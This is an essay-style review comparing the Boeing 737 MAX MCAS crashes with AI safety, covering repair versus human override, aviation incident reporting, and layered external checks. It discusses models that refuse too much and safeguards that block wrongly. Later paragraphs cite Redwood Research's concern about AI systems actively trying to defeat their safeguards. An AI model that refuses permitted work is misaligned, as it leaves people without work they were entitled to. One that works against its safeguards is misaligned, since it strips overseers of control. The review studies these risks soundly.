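MCAS appears often in writing about AI. The OECD's incident monitor classes it as an AI system in *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), although a machine generated that label. Engineers wrote the fixed rules that MCAS followed, so they could find and change the one that let a single vane trigger it. A developer can retrain a model that refuses too much, but usually can't point to one rule that caused the refusals.

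Most of the lessons from MCAS favour repair or an override. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) recommends redundant sensors and systems that let people intervene without resistance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) focuses on how Boeing expanded the software's authority during development while its own employees did much of the safety analysis for the FAA. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) opens with the two crashes and examines audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. In *Harness as an Asset* (2026), an automatic check blocks any AI output that breaks a fixed requirement, and a team can override it only through a formal, recorded decision. This process would discourage casual overrides, but a pilot with seconds to act could not use it.

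A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center comes closer to supporting reliance on operators. It concludes from the 737 MAX that a person with operational control and a full understanding of the system significantly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Few users fully understand an AI model, and its developers don't fully understand it either.

Other authors focus more on aviation's institutions. Airlines analyse recorder data from every flight to find dangerous trends before they cause an accident, and Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, recommends that AI companies share similar data. *Beyond Training* (2026) supports independent investigators and incident reports that don't expose the reporter to liability. If AI companies adopted these practices and included false blocks in the data, they would have much better estimates of how often safeguards act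 wrongly.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the engineering comparison furthest in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue that developers should stop trying to make the model itself trustworthy and instead treat it as an untrusted component, checked from outside by several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. This supports keeping external classifiers and action checks and relying less on trained refusals. They accept that correct behaviour is hard to specify for a general-purpose agent, and that a model working as intended can still do harm in the wrong hands.

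Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* rejects safety engineering as the most relevant comparison, for two reasons. Engineering failures mostly come from unexpected interactions between the parts of a complex system, whereas an AI system will probably not have much structure that people designed. Engineering failures are also mostly not adversarial, whereas its concern is AI systems that actively try to defeat their safeguards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts broad lessons from aviation, such as independent validation, but adds that AI may gain capabilities nobody foresaw and that people may use it unpredictably. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's certification requirements can apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself.

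*The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, by a practising safety engineer, replies that engineers underestimate how new the problem is and that AI researchers discard useful methods. The engineer's teams already design autonomous vehicles on the assumption that the machine will interpret its instructions in the most inconvenient way possible. This partly answers the objection about adversaries, but a machine that misreads instructions is easier to plan for than one that hides its intentions or a person who keeps trying new attacks.

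Redwood Research's objection about adversaries is decisive against removing misuse classifiers from a public service, because there is no well-meaning operator to take over. It matters much less for an action check in a vetted laboratory, provided that the agent is not working against its users. Redwood's objection about structure mainly weakens the case for repair. Engineers traced the Metro's false push at Cincinnati to water in a connector, and could then deal with the cause. A developer who retrains a classifier can measure whether it makes fewer mistakes on test requests, but can be less sure that the same fault won't return on untested ones.
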